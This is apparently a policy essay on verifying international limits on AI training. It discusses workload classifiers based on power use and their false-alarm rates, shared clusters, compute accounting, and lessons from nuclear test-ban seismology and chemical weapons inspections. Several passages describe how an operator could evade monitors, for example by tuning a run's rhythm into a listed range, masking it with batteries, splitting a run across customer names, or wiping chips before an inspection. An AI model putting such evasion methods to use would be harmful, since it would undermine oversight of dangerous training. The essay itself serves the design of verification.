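$$\lambda_k=M_k^{\top}\lambda_{k+1}+R^{-1}(x_k-y_k),\qquad \lambda_{K+1}=0,$$

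where *M*ₖ is the matrix of derivatives of the model at step *k*. The slope of *J* with respect to the starting state is then *B*⁻¹(*x*₀ − *x*_b) + λ₀, and the program uses it to correct *x*₀.

Training a neural network uses the same backward step. A network passes its input through a series of layers. The training program carries the error δ back from the last layer to the first by

$$\delta_l=F_l^{\top}\delta_{l+1},$$

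where *F*ₗ is the matrix of derivatives of layer *l* with respect to its input. Layers take the place of time steps, and both programs store results from the forward run for use on the way back. The main difference lies in what they correct at the end. 4D-Var corrects the starting state and leaves the model alone, whereas training corrects the weights inside the layers.

Seismic inversion uses the same method to map underground rock. Surveyors send vibrations into the earth from many points and record the echoes. A program simulates the waves passing through an estimated map of the rock, sends the mismatch between simulated and recorded echoes backwards through the simulation, and adjusts the map. It can process each survey point on a different chip and add the corrections together before updating the map. Large training runs often divide a batch of examples among chips in the same way, so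 both workloads can repeat a cycle of calculating, exchanging results and updating.

Scientists now also use machine-learning software for the backward step. *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation* (2024) describes a version of 4D-Var that gets its derivatives from JAX, a software library that AI developers also use to train networks. This avoids the usual laborious step of writing a separate backward model by hand. The paper demonstrates the method on small mathematical models of atmospheric flow and on a machine-learning model that imitates such a flow.

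That last demonstration would be a difficult case for an agreement. The program sends errors backwards through a trained model but corrects only its estimate of the weather, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Most proposals would define this as inference, even though it includes the backward pass that usually marks training. Other weather research does train networks. *Adjoint-Matching Neural Network Surrogates for Fast 4D-Var Data Assimilation* (2021) describes training a network to imitate a physical model, with an extra penalty when the network's backward calculation differs from the physical model's. A weather centre could run the physical simulation, the training and the correction through a finished network in the same week. Only the training changes weights, and it would probably fall far below any limit.

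Whether a classifier would flag an adjoint simulation is an open question, since none of the 2026 classifier studies names an adjoint code among its test workloads or gives a false-alarm rate for one. The answer probably depends on which signal the classifier uses. Rahman and Tajdari's second forest uses regular rhythm, which adjoint simulations have. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the weight update is the clearest sign of training. An adjoint program instead updates a weather state or a rock map, which may take far less time than updating every weight of a large model. Both classifiers also start by separating AI work from other work, and an adjoint code might be cleared at that stage.

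The scientific codes in the tests were simpler than complete scientific programs, which move through many operations in phases. Rahman and Tajdari ran 65 scientific jobs, including the fast Fourier transform, a way of breaking a signal into frequencies, and the simulation of many bodies that attract one another. Gargiulo and Kulp used an idle chip and 24 loops that each repeated a single operation, such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices. *Minos* (2026) measured LSMS, a program for studying materials, and found short bursts of very high power. Between bursts the chip was nearly idle for long periods because the main processor was doing the rest of the work, a pattern that a loop of one operation does not reproduce.

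The choice of detector matters at least as much as the choice of test programs. When Kimpson ran undeclared but ordinary non-AI loops, a detector fitted only to declared work was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time, while a classifier fitted to labelled examples from the same chip raised no alarm. A weather centre monitored with the first kind of detector would have to declare and record its simulation codes in advance, and any code it forgot would set off an alarm for as long as it ran. Ansari notes that power readings cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular simulation or financial modelling without other signals, so they would not resolve such an alarm on their own.

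Most weather centres could easily show that a flagged run was a forecast. They publish forecasts on a fixed schedule, and much of their software and data is already open to other scientists, so an inspector could ask for the code and observations behind one run and check that they produce the published result. This would be harder for seismic processing, where the data may belong to an energy company that paid a great deal for it, and a government laboratory that simulates weapons could not show its inputs to a rival at all. An agreement could let such sites register in advance and accept other evidence from them, for instance that their chips lack the fast connections that large training runs need. Otherwise it would be hardest on sites whose secrecy has nothing to do with AI.

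### Clusters that serve customers and train on the same chips

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes how inference load varies with user demand by hour and by day of the week, whereas a large training run keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months. Idle chips are expensive, so an operator has a strong reason to give them other work when demand falls. Training suits these periods because it can usually wait and, if the program saves its progress, stop and start again.

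In *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026) simulated a site that runs both training and inference. They used records of 98,000 jobs from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 44 million requests to language models on Microsoft's cloud. Customers' requests took chips first, and waiting training jobs filled the gaps. Inference rose from midday into the evening while the other work declined, so the total was flatter than either part. Sites with a mixture often used power more steadily than sites with only one type of work.

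When training and inference share chips, a verifier has more difficulty telling them apart by training's steady power use and inference's daily rhythm. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) compares artificial daily profiles by load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. The load factor was 98.7 per cent for a training site, 95.4 per cent for a mixed site and 92.3 per cent for an inference site. Because the training and inference sites differ by only about six percentage points, a busy inference site that runs small permitted jobs at night could have a profile close to that of a site devoted to one forbidden run.

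Correctly classifying night-time work as training would not be enough either, because whoever enforces the agreement would also need to know how large the training is. Suppose an operator trains on 5,000 chips for eight hours a night over 90 nights. That comes to 3.6 million chip-hours, the same as running those chips without a break for 30 days. The hours could belong to hundreds of customers adapting small models or to one large model trained in instalments, and a classifier would label both as training. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their site-level detector has this problem, since it would also detect permitted fine-tuning. To tell which job a signal belongs to and how large it is, they would need measurements of total energy, which put only a weak limit on the possible amount of computing when an operator is trying to cheat.

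Operators can also run several jobs on one chip at the same time. Kimpson tested this as a way to hide training, with a training program using whatever capacity the declared inference left spare. An honest operator may also share a chip between two customers to use spare capacity. Gargiulo and Kulp released two versions of their classifier, one fitted only to honest recordings and one also fitted to disguised workloads. On Kimpson's recordings, the second version caught all the training hidden in this way but also flagged every window in which a model was only processing prompts. The first flagged 2.4 per cent of those prompt-processing windows but missed every window of the hardest hidden run.

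The errors on prompt reading are worrying because Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier had learned from examples of prompt reading and still misread it when another researcher ran a smaller model and recorded it with different settings. One model on one chip is weak evidence for a general failure rate, but it shows that a threshold chosen on one set of recordings can produce constant false alarms on another, even when both states would describe the work in the two sets the same way.

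Prompt reading is likely to matter more in large services, where some operators dedicate groups of servers to it. Kimpson and colleagues warn that such a group under steady demand, or a bulk job that tests a model on thousands of questions, may repeat a training-like cycle. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) reports measurements that support this warning, with the power use of inference showing a distinct peak at about 1.3 cycles per second. The site-level detector searches for training between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, so this peak falls within its range. The detector's simulated inference had no steady rhythm.

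On a site power meter, ordinary customer traffic should be much less visible than a single large training run. A training run keeps its chips in step, so a hundred servers produce about a hundred times the power swing of one. When servers repeat their cycles out of step with one another, their swings partly cancel and the total grows only with the square root of the number of servers, so a hundred produce about ten times the swing of one. The swings of bulk jobs that start and move together may not cancel.

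Ordinary equipment can also produce misleading readings on a site meter. In measurements on one chip, Kimpson and colleagues found a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second that came from the chip's own power management whenever its load varied. They suggest that a verifier keep a list of such rhythms for each site and discard matches, as astronomers do when they search for gravitational waves. The list would spare honest operators some false alarms, but an operator who knew it could slow a training run until its rhythm fell within a listed range. Batteries installed to smooth a site's demand on the power grid can also hide the rhythm of training, and an inspector would then have to decide whether the operator also intended them to conceal it.

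For a shared site, the most useful evidence is an account of how every chip-hour was used, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of jobs, inspectors check a sample of the entries, and the operator then shows that the unverified hours are too few for a forbidden run. This would let a cloud provider respond to a flag without opening every customer's files. It also shifts the dispute to whether separate entries are separate jobs. Forty small training jobs under forty customer names may come from forty universities or from one laboratory, and the provider would need to know its customers well enough to tell.

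### What researchers tested their classifiers on

Researchers have classified ordinary computing jobs for years, usually to help managers plan power use or find wasted capacity. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 challenge built on jobs from the MIT Supercloud, a large research computer, as evidence that software can separate AI from other work when nobody is hiding anything. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy in recognising AI training across ten model designs, using classifiers fitted to data such as the Supercloud's. The classifiers used power consumption, network traffic, and how busy the processors and memory were.

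These results came from real jobs, so in one respect they are more useful than the cleaner collections of 2026. They are still a poor guide to false alarms between states, because accuracy combines missed training with false flags and no state had a reason to disguise its work. If 5 per cent of the 98,000 jobs that Majumder and colleagues took from the same centre were misclassified, there would be 4,900 errors, most of which a computing manager could ignore but inspectors might have to explain.

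*Minos*, a more recent paper with a similar aim, groups programs with similar patterns of power use, whatever the programs are for, so that managers can set power limits well. A verifier could use that kind of grouping to choose which permitted programs to test first. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that no published study had measured the false-alarm rate of detecting training from power use. Studies published since then give some rates, but from a narrow range of permitted work.

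| Study | Permitted AI work in the tests | Other work in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 352 inference runs, of which 264 used language models | 185 runs: 65 scientific, 36 cryptocurrency mining, 36 rendering or video, 34 idle, 14 other |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 17 language models reading prompts | an idle chip and 24 single-operation loops |
| Kimpson | one small model reading prompts and generating text | an idle chip and simple non-AI loops |
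| Kimpson and colleagues | simulated inference with eight small training jobs | simulated loads with a training-like cycle |

Rahman and Tajdari say their collection lacks three important kinds of work: inference that serves many users at once, data processing, and predictive analytics, such as sales forecasting. Many commercial data centres do this work every day. Data processing may alternate between reading files and calculating, and a service with many users changes its mix of prompt reading and text generation from second to second. The published false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent may not hold for either.

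Adding more programs to the tests would help only if researchers report errors for each program, because an average can hide one common weather code that fails every time. The tests also need to cover different days. Kimpson made reference recordings from about four minutes of text generation and found that checking against them flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Customers, models and software change far more on a shared cluster than they did in that experiment, and Kimpson did not test how the effort of keeping the reference up to date grows with the number of declared jobs.

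## The nuclear test ban: inspection quotas and disputed accusations

Seismologists had to separate suspicious events from ordinary ones before anyone tried it with computing jobs. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. To enforce it underground, a monitor would have to recognise a few small explosions among thousands of earthquakes, and any doubtful tremor could lead one state to demand an inspection on another's territory. The governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In the 1980s, and again in 1997, American officials accused Moscow of breaking limits on testing, and both times much of the case rested on errors in their own estimates.

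### How an earthquake differs from an explosion

An underground explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock, so it sends out mainly P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slide past each other. That motion produces mainly S waves, which shake the rock from side to side, along with strong surface waves.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, describes identifying seismic events as a process of elimination. Seismologists could first classify more than 90 per cent of the events in the Soviet Union as earthquakes because they were too deep or in an implausible place for a test. For the rest, they compared the strength of the different types of seismic wave.

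These signs weaken as events get smaller. Surface waves may be too faint to measure, and depth estimates have wide margins of error. Mines and quarries also set off chemical explosions, which produce nearly the same signal as a nuclear explosion of the same size. To hide a test, a state could set it off in a large underground cavity, which can make the low-frequency signal 70 times weaker.

Small earthquakes are also far more common than large ones. The number *N* of earthquakes per year worldwide at or above magnitude *m* is roughly

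$$\log_{10}N = 7.47-0.9\,m,$$

so each whole step down in magnitude multiplies the count by about eight. Soviet land areas had about 183 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, and about 500 of magnitude 3.5 or more. Magnitude 4 corresponds to an explosion of about 1 kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) that nobody has tried to muffle.

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that stations outside the Soviet Union could identify at least 90 per cent of events at or above magnitude 4. If they failed to identify the other 10 per cent, about 18 earthquakes a year on Soviet land would remain unexplained. With stations inside the country as well, a network could identify the same 90 per cent at magnitude 3.5, but there would be 500 earthquakes a year at or above that threshold, so 50 could remain unexplained. A better network could therefore leave more events unexplained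 if the parties used it to look for smaller tests.

### Three inspections a year or seven

In July and August 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva studied how a monitor could detect secret tests. The day after it ended, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing from 31 October, and on that date the three governments opened formal negotiations there. The pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union and then the United States resumed testing.

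During these years, seismologists could only forecast how many tremors a network would leave unidentified, and the forecast changed whenever they revised their methods. Some had expected explosions to produce almost no Love waves, which are surface waves that shake the ground sideways, but in the early 1960s they found that some explosions produced strong ones. An estimate that relied on Love waves to tell explosions from earthquakes would have been too optimistic. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, theoretical distinctions of this kind afterwards carried little weight until they had passed tests on recordings of real earthquakes and explosions.

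The forecast also depended on the earthquake magnitude assumed to match a test of a given size. By the formula above, an error of 0.3 in that magnitude changes the number of earthquakes in question by a factor of nearly two. The two governments' experts could therefore reach very different counts without either side being dishonest.

In arms control, a state usually assumes as a precaution that the other side will cheat if it feels sure of escaping detection. Washington therefore treated every unidentified tremor as a possible test, and only an inspection could settle some of them. The Soviet government wanted fewer inspections because it feared that inspectors would spy. It also had less to gain from inspections, because outsiders could learn much more about American activities than Soviet ones without them. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that this difference in openness could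 lead the United States to insist on stricter checks than Moscow thought necessary, and so appear to be obstructing an agreement.

By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three on-site inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach negotiators on AI, Daley (2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so the gap of four inspections a year was not the only obstacle to a complete ban.

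How much four inspections would have mattered can be worked out for an invented case. Suppose that *N* unidentified events include *k* secret tests, and that inspectors choose *q* events at random. The chance that they visit at least one test is

$$1-\binom{N-k}{q}\Big/\binom{N}{q}.$$

The 1988 estimate, which the negotiators did not have, gives a figure of 18 unexplained events. If one of the 18 was a test, three randomly chosen inspections would reach it 17 per cent of the time and seven would reach it 39 per cent of the time. If a state tested three times in the year, the chances of reaching at least one test would rise to 44 and 80 per cent. Inspectors could do better by choosing the most suspicious events, although a visit might also fail to find the evidence.

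Better identification would have helped about as much as the extra inspections. With eight unidentified events instead of 18, three inspections would have a 38 per cent chance of reaching a single test, almost the same as seven inspections among 18. Likewise, if states in a computing agreement set a yearly quota of inspections, each false flag can use up an inspection needed for a real one, so lowering the false-alarm rate can help as much as several extra inspections. A quota also limits how often a suspicious state can disturb an innocent one, so a host might prefer a small quota even when it has nothing to hide.

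The treaty the three governments signed in August 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where testing was hardest to verify without inspections. It ended a serious source of radioactive pollution, but the number of tests did not fall, and the signatories kept developing new warheads by testing underground.

Seismologists continued to disagree about whether a complete ban could be verified. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that networks of instruments could monitor one even if a state took extreme measures to hide its tests. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, concluded that even extensive networks inside the other country could not guarantee the identification of every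 explosion, and that each nation would have to make a political and military judgement about the risk. These positions are partly compatible, because a network can miss some explosions and still make cheating a bad gamble.

### Measuring Soviet tests with a formula from Nevada

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the yield, or explosive energy, of underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 13 kilotons. Monitors now had to measure an explosion's yield from thousands of kilometres away, as well as detect the explosion.

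Seismologists measured the height of the P wave on their recordings and corrected it for distance to get a magnitude *m*. They then converted the magnitude into a yield *Y* in kilotons, using

$$m=a+b\log_{10}Y+c.$$

They had found *a* and *b* from American and French tests of known yield. The last term, *c*, corrects for geological differences between the site of those tests and the site of the test being measured.

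The correction mattered because the two countries' main test sites were on different rock. Nevada is geologically young, and the hot, perhaps partly molten rock deep beneath it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is on old, cold rock that transmits the wave well. An explosion of the same size therefore produced a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan. Comparisons with surface waves, which largely avoid the hot rock, put the difference at about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units.

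An analyst who leaves out *c* overstates the yield by a factor of 10^(*c*/*b*). The US government kept its constants secret, but with an illustrative *b* of 0.8, a Soviet test at exactly 150 kilotons would look like one of about 360 to 470 kilotons. Even a correction that was too small by 0.1 would make it look like 200 kilotons. The same mistake could distort an inspection quota. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would expect a 1-kiloton Soviet test to resemble a smaller earthquake than it actually would, and would roughly double the number of earthquakes counted as possible tests.

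Panels of seismologists repeatedly advised American officials during the 1970s and 1980s to subtract more for the geology, and the government increased its correction several times. But Richards and Kim (1997), two seismologists at Columbia University, recall that research in the 1970s had revealed the bias, and that changing the official procedure took more than ten years of argument.

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment examined the claim the following year. Depending on the method, about 10 of the more than 200 Soviet explosions since the treaty was signed could have central estimates above 150 kilotons. When seismologists applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. Statistical studies, including one from Livermore,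 found the Soviet record consistent with compliance.

This was a good and easy test of the accusation. American officials knew the true yields of their own explosions, so they could see how often their method would have led them to accuse a state they knew to be innocent.

### How high a reading has to be

Even with the right geological correction, yield estimates scatter around the true value. If a state tests repeatedly at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half of the estimates will be above it. The government described its method as accurate to within "a factor of two", meaning that the true yield would fall between half and double the estimate 95 times out of 100. On that basis, the Office of Technology Assessment calculated that 20 Soviet tests at the limit would have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one estimate of 225 kilotons or more.

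In early 1987 a Pentagon official, Robert Barker, explained the factor-of-two uncertainty to Senate committees by saying that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might be as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, because it made the edge of the range sound likely. Fewer than 1 in 40 tests of 300 kilotons would measure 150 or less. Two such tests would both measure that low about 1 time in 1,600, and three about 1 time in 64,000.

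That multiplication works only if the errors are random. A state cannot plan around a random error, which is as likely to make its secret test look bigger as smaller, but it could plan around a systematic one. For example, a geological correction that was too large would shrink every estimate by the same proportion. Officials who resisted a larger correction were therefore right to worry, since overcorrecting would have let the Soviet Union test above the limit unnoticed. The remedy was to measure the correction at the Soviet site.

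The report compared the treaty to a speed limit. Police officers do not issue a ticket at 58.7 miles per hour in a 55 zone, because neither the radar nor the car's speedometer is that exact. By the same reasoning, it would take a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation had probably taken place. How good a rule that is depends on the accuracy of the method. If *f* is the factor of uncertainty, *L* the reading at which a state makes an accusation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, a test of true yield *Y* will exceed *L* with probability

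$$\Phi\!\left(1.96\,\frac{\ln(Y/L)}{\ln f}\right).$$

The table applies this formula to tests exactly at the limit and tests at double the limit, assuming the geological correction is right.

| Factor of uncertainty | 150-kiloton tests that read above 190 | Reading that keeps false alarms to 1 in 100 | 300-kiloton tests that exceed that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the government's figure) | 25% | about 340 kilotons | 36% |
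| 1.5 (newer methods) | 13% | about 240 kilotons | 85% |
| 1.3 (a calibrated site) | 4% | about 205 kilotons | more than 99% |

With a measurement uncertainty of a factor of two, a state that avoided nearly all false accusations would miss most tests at twice the limit. With a factor of 1.3, it would catch nearly all of them. As with a classifier, only better measurement can reduce both kinds of error at once.

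Seismologists could make some of the improvement without Soviet help by combining yield estimates from P waves, surface waves and a third type of wave that travels through the crust. The random errors in these estimates were largely independent, so three methods that were each accurate to a factor of two would together be accurate to a factor of about 1.5. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the estimates share, such as a wrong correction for the site. To reduce shared errors, the two governments needed to calibrate the estimates by setting off explosions of known yield at the site and recording the signals.

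The treaty included a calibration plan to make estimates of Soviet tests more accurate, but the plan would start only after ratification. The Senate had declined to approve the treaty, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure those tests accurately enough. Many experts also doubted the plan, since the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields that the other reported. In 1987 the two governments avoided this problem by agreeing to measure explosions at each other's sites, and teams of scientists made preparatory visits in January 1988.

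The standard of proof also became stricter. In 1974 American officials accepted an uncertainty of a factor of two, or about 2.5 by the stricter convention used in the 1980s. By 1987 they wanted 1.3, the accuracy claimed for the administration's favoured method, which used a cable buried beside the bomb and required foreign staff at the test site. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that the required accuracy should depend on the risk of cheating, not on the appeal of a particular instrument.

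The negotiators knew that bomb designers could not predict a yield exactly, so they recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Either side could ask for consultations about them. An agreement on AI training could make the same allowance for runs that slightly overshoot a limit, although a state might then treat the allowance as part of the limit.

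### The Kara Sea tremor of August 1997

By 1997 the United States and Russia had signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it had not entered into force. Early on 16 August that year, instruments detected a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested bombs until 1990. Smith (1997) reported in the Washington Post article *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* that computers at a monitoring centre in Virginia took about an hour to place the tremor at sea, more than 60 miles from the islands.

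The CIA had other reasons for suspicion. Satellite photographs showed the Russians lowering equipment into the ground at the test site and running cables to nearby buildings, as they had done before earlier nuclear tests. The head of the atomic energy ministry had recently visited the site. The tremor came close to five in the morning local time, consistent with the punctual timing of earlier tests.

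On 18 August a committee of government specialists, chaired by the CIA, met to review the data. It discarded the signals from stations in Russia and Sweden because it considered them badly calibrated. This made the location less certain, and the committee concluded that the tremor had probably occurred at sea but could have been at the test site.

The analysts then mistakenly left this caution out of their alert to senior officials. They placed the tremor at the test site and listed the coordinates of an old nuclear test instead of the likely position at sea. Two days later, officials at the National Security Council met and ordered a diplomatic effort to get an explanation from Moscow. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador and complained strongly, and the senior American diplomat in Moscow did the same at the Foreign Ministry.

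Ringdal (1997) reports that the Norwegian seismic institute quickly established that the tremor was at least 100 kilometres from the test site. Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that it was offshore. The suspicion became public a week later, in a story that Nilsen (1997), writing for the environmental group Bellona, credits to the Washington Times. American officials confirmed detecting an event with "explosive characteristics" near the Russian site. Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, called it "an ordinary earthquake", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997). The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Russia also demanded an apology.

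The seismic evidence supported Mikhailov. Richards and Kim set it out in the journal *Nature* that October:

- Every plausible calculation of the position put the tremor under the Kara Sea, where the water was about 400 metres deep. A secret test there would have needed a huge drilling operation, and nobody had seen one.
- P waves travel faster than S waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. At a station in northern Finland the gap was about eight seconds longer than it had been for a nuclear test at the Russian site in 1990, so the tremor was farther away.
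- At the same station, the P waves were weak compared with the S waves, as they are in earthquakes.
- A smaller tremor followed about four hours later. Aftershocks are common after earthquakes, but a small explosion there would not have produced a detectable one.

The gap between arrivals was enough to rule out the test site. An ordinary research station recorded it because the closest station in the treaty's network was out of operation that day.

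The US government took much longer to correct the accusation than to make it. The CIA's committee concluded in early September that the tremor had occurred at sea and had nothing to do with the activity at the test site, but its report was classified. In mid-October Robert Bell, an official at the National Security Council, still told Smith that the event was "more likely than not explosive in nature". On 4 November the CIA released the findings of an outside panel. The panel agreed that Russia had carried out experiments related to nuclear weapons at the site in mid-August, but found that the tremor was "almost certainly" unconnected with them and was not nuclear. It did not say whether the tremor had been an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

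That was eleven weeks after the alert. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) also criticizes the delay, since the location alone was strong evidence of an earthquake. The government's caution was partly excusable, because seismologists had confirmed only one earlier earthquake near Novaya Zemlya and had little to compare the new one with. An intelligence official told Smith that the agency wanted positive evidence before calling the tremor an earthquake. The agency had not required the same standard of evidence before suggesting it was a nuclear test.

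The episode did harm beyond an angry exchange with Moscow. President Clinton sent the test-ban treaty to the Senate on 23 September, while his own officials were still calling the event unresolved. The director of the monitoring centre was due to present its analysis at a scientific meeting two days later, but the Defence Department had withdrawn permission. Richards and Kim complained that some people were using the event as evidence that nobody could verify the treaty, although the network had detected a very small tremor and located it within an hour. The Federation of American Scientists expected the accusation to play a key part in the debate over the treaty. In *Testing the CTB Regime*, the Arms Control Association said the panel had left a misleading impression of the network's abilities by refusing to call the event an earthquake.

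Russia said the work at the site consisted of "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a chain reaction and which the treaty allows. The United States was doing similar work in Nevada, and the administration had rejected a proposal to let international observers watch it. If each government had let the other see its experiments, the activity at the Russian site might have looked less like preparation for a bomb.

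### Correcting and publishing an estimate before using it

A workload classifier fitted only to NVIDIA chips, like Rahman and Tajdari's, could err consistently in one direction in a data centre full of Huawei chips, as the Nevada formula did for explosions in Kazakhstan. The equivalent of a calibration explosion would be a set of training and inference jobs that both states know in advance, run on the host's own machines while inspectors record the signals. Both sides would have to be present, because neither would trust figures that the other had produced alone. They would have to repeat the exercise when the host changed its chips or software.

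The American tests that appeared to exceed 150 kilotons suggest another check a state could make without anyone's permission. Before accusing a rival, it could run the classifier on its own data centres at the same threshold and count the flags. If its own permitted work produces as many flags as the rival's work, the rival's flags are weak evidence of cheating. A government might not want to publish the result, which would reveal something about its own computing, but it could still use the result to decide whether to send a question.

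An agreement would also need a deadline for dealing with new evidence of bias. Otherwise, scientists might know about an error for ten years while diplomats kept using the old figures, as happened with the Soviet yields. A technical panel from both states could review the correction every year and after any disputed flag. The panel should be able to raise or lower it, because a correction that favors the host too much makes cheating easier.

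An estimate must be reported with its uncertainty. In 1997 the specialists were unsure of the location, but the message to policymakers left out that doubt, and policymakers acted on a claim that the specialists had not made. A clarification request about a flagged job should therefore state the false-alarm rate for that kind of job and the permitted activities that could produce the same signal. It should mention any other reason for suspicion separately, because the activity at the Russian site made analysts readier to believe in a test and so unintentionally lowered their threshold.

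Opponents of an agreement can use published uncertainty against it. Daley warns that they can present every hypothetical way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement, and the Pentagon's use of the factor of two in 1987 shows how easily a margin of error becomes a claim about cheating. The better response is to publish more detail about the uncertainty. Senators who heard that a 300-kiloton test might be measured as 150 kilotons could also have heard how unlikely that was, and how quickly the odds fell with a second or third test. For a classifier, the equivalent figures would be the chance of missing one forbidden run and the chance of missing it throughout a month of monitoring. Both figures need to account for errors that repeat.

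The Office of Technology Assessment also proposed setting a limit that existing instruments could monitor with confidence, such as 10 kilotons, and lowering it as experience with the network grew. States could similarly regulate only the largest training runs at first and extend the agreement to smaller ones as they learned how often the classifier was wrong. That would leave some dangerous training outside the agreement in its early years, which is a serious objection if developers soon need less computing to build a dangerous model.

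States should also keep a record of false alarms. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest monitoring systems for nuclear agreements, including the network that monitors for nuclear tests. That finding concerns whether the systems detected attempted violations, so it leaves out false accusations against innocent states. The completed network was expected to register about 20,000 seismic disturbances a year. If analysts wrongly suspected 1 in 1,000 of them, they would raise 20 false suspicions a year. Someone would need the authority to withdraw each one promptly, and to do so publicly if the accusation had become public.

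## Challenge inspections in the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties

The 1963 talks stalled partly over how many inspections a year to allow. Two later treaties let one state demand an inspection on another's territory, and neither sets a quota. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of a council of member states votes to stop it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, requires a majority of a similar council to approve the inspection. Each voting rule sets a threshold for how strong a suspicion must be before inspectors travel.

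### From a question to an inspection under the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its 193 members comply. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, carry out inspections, and 41 members at a time sit on its Executive Council. *Article IX*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules for handling suspected violations.

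A state that doubts another's compliance should first ask it directly, "whenever possible". The other state must reply within 10 days with enough information to settle the doubt and an explanation of how that information settles it.

A state that suspects another can also send its question through the Executive Council, which must forward it within 24 hours. The other state again has 10 days to reply. If the reply is inadequate, the Council can ask for more information and have a group of experts examine the evidence. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state that raised the question can request a special session of all the members. The Council tells every member about each question it handles, so a question can stay private only if one state asks the other directly.

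A state may skip all of this and request a challenge inspection at once. It can name any place on another member's territory, and the other state has no right to refuse. The request must include the information behind the suspicion. The idea was radical when US Vice President George Bush proposed it in 1984, because the United States and the Soviet Union had not yet carried out even routine inspections of each other's weapons.

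The OPCW's Director-General checks that the request is complete and notifies the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the requesting state nor the suspected state may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must agree.

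The Council therefore does not judge whether the suspicion is likely to be right, so a state acting in good faith on little evidence should get its inspection.

### What the inspected state may hide

Once the inspectors arrive, the host has "the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance", and also the right to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex sets out how the host can do both. Only specially designated inspectors may take part, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

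The host can negotiate over the boundary of the inspected area, but it must let the team inside within 108 hours of landing. The inspection then lasts at most 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Under the managed access rules, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to testing whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It may also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random, which keeps most of the site closed but prevents the host from predicting which buildings they will enter. If the host closes off part of the site, it must try to answer the inspectors' question some other way.

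A wait of four and a half days outside a suspected chemical weapons site gives the operator time to remove evidence, but inspectors can watch the exits, and traces of a chemical can survive a clean-up. The operator of a computing site could stop a training run within minutes and overwrite the chips' memory, so inspectors under a computing agreement would depend much more on measurements and records made before the inspection request.

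The inspectors report the facts they found and how far the host cooperated. The Executive Council then considers whether anyone has broken the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. A state that was simply mistaken has not abused that right. The only penalty Article IX names for abuse is that the accuser may have to pay some of the inspection's costs.

### Why nobody has asked for one

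By July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No state had used the treaty's separate procedure for investigating an alleged use of chemical weapons either. Inspectors have therefore used managed access under Article IX only in training. In May 2025, for example, 13 inspectors practised challenge-inspection scenarios in Slovakia with real chemical agents.

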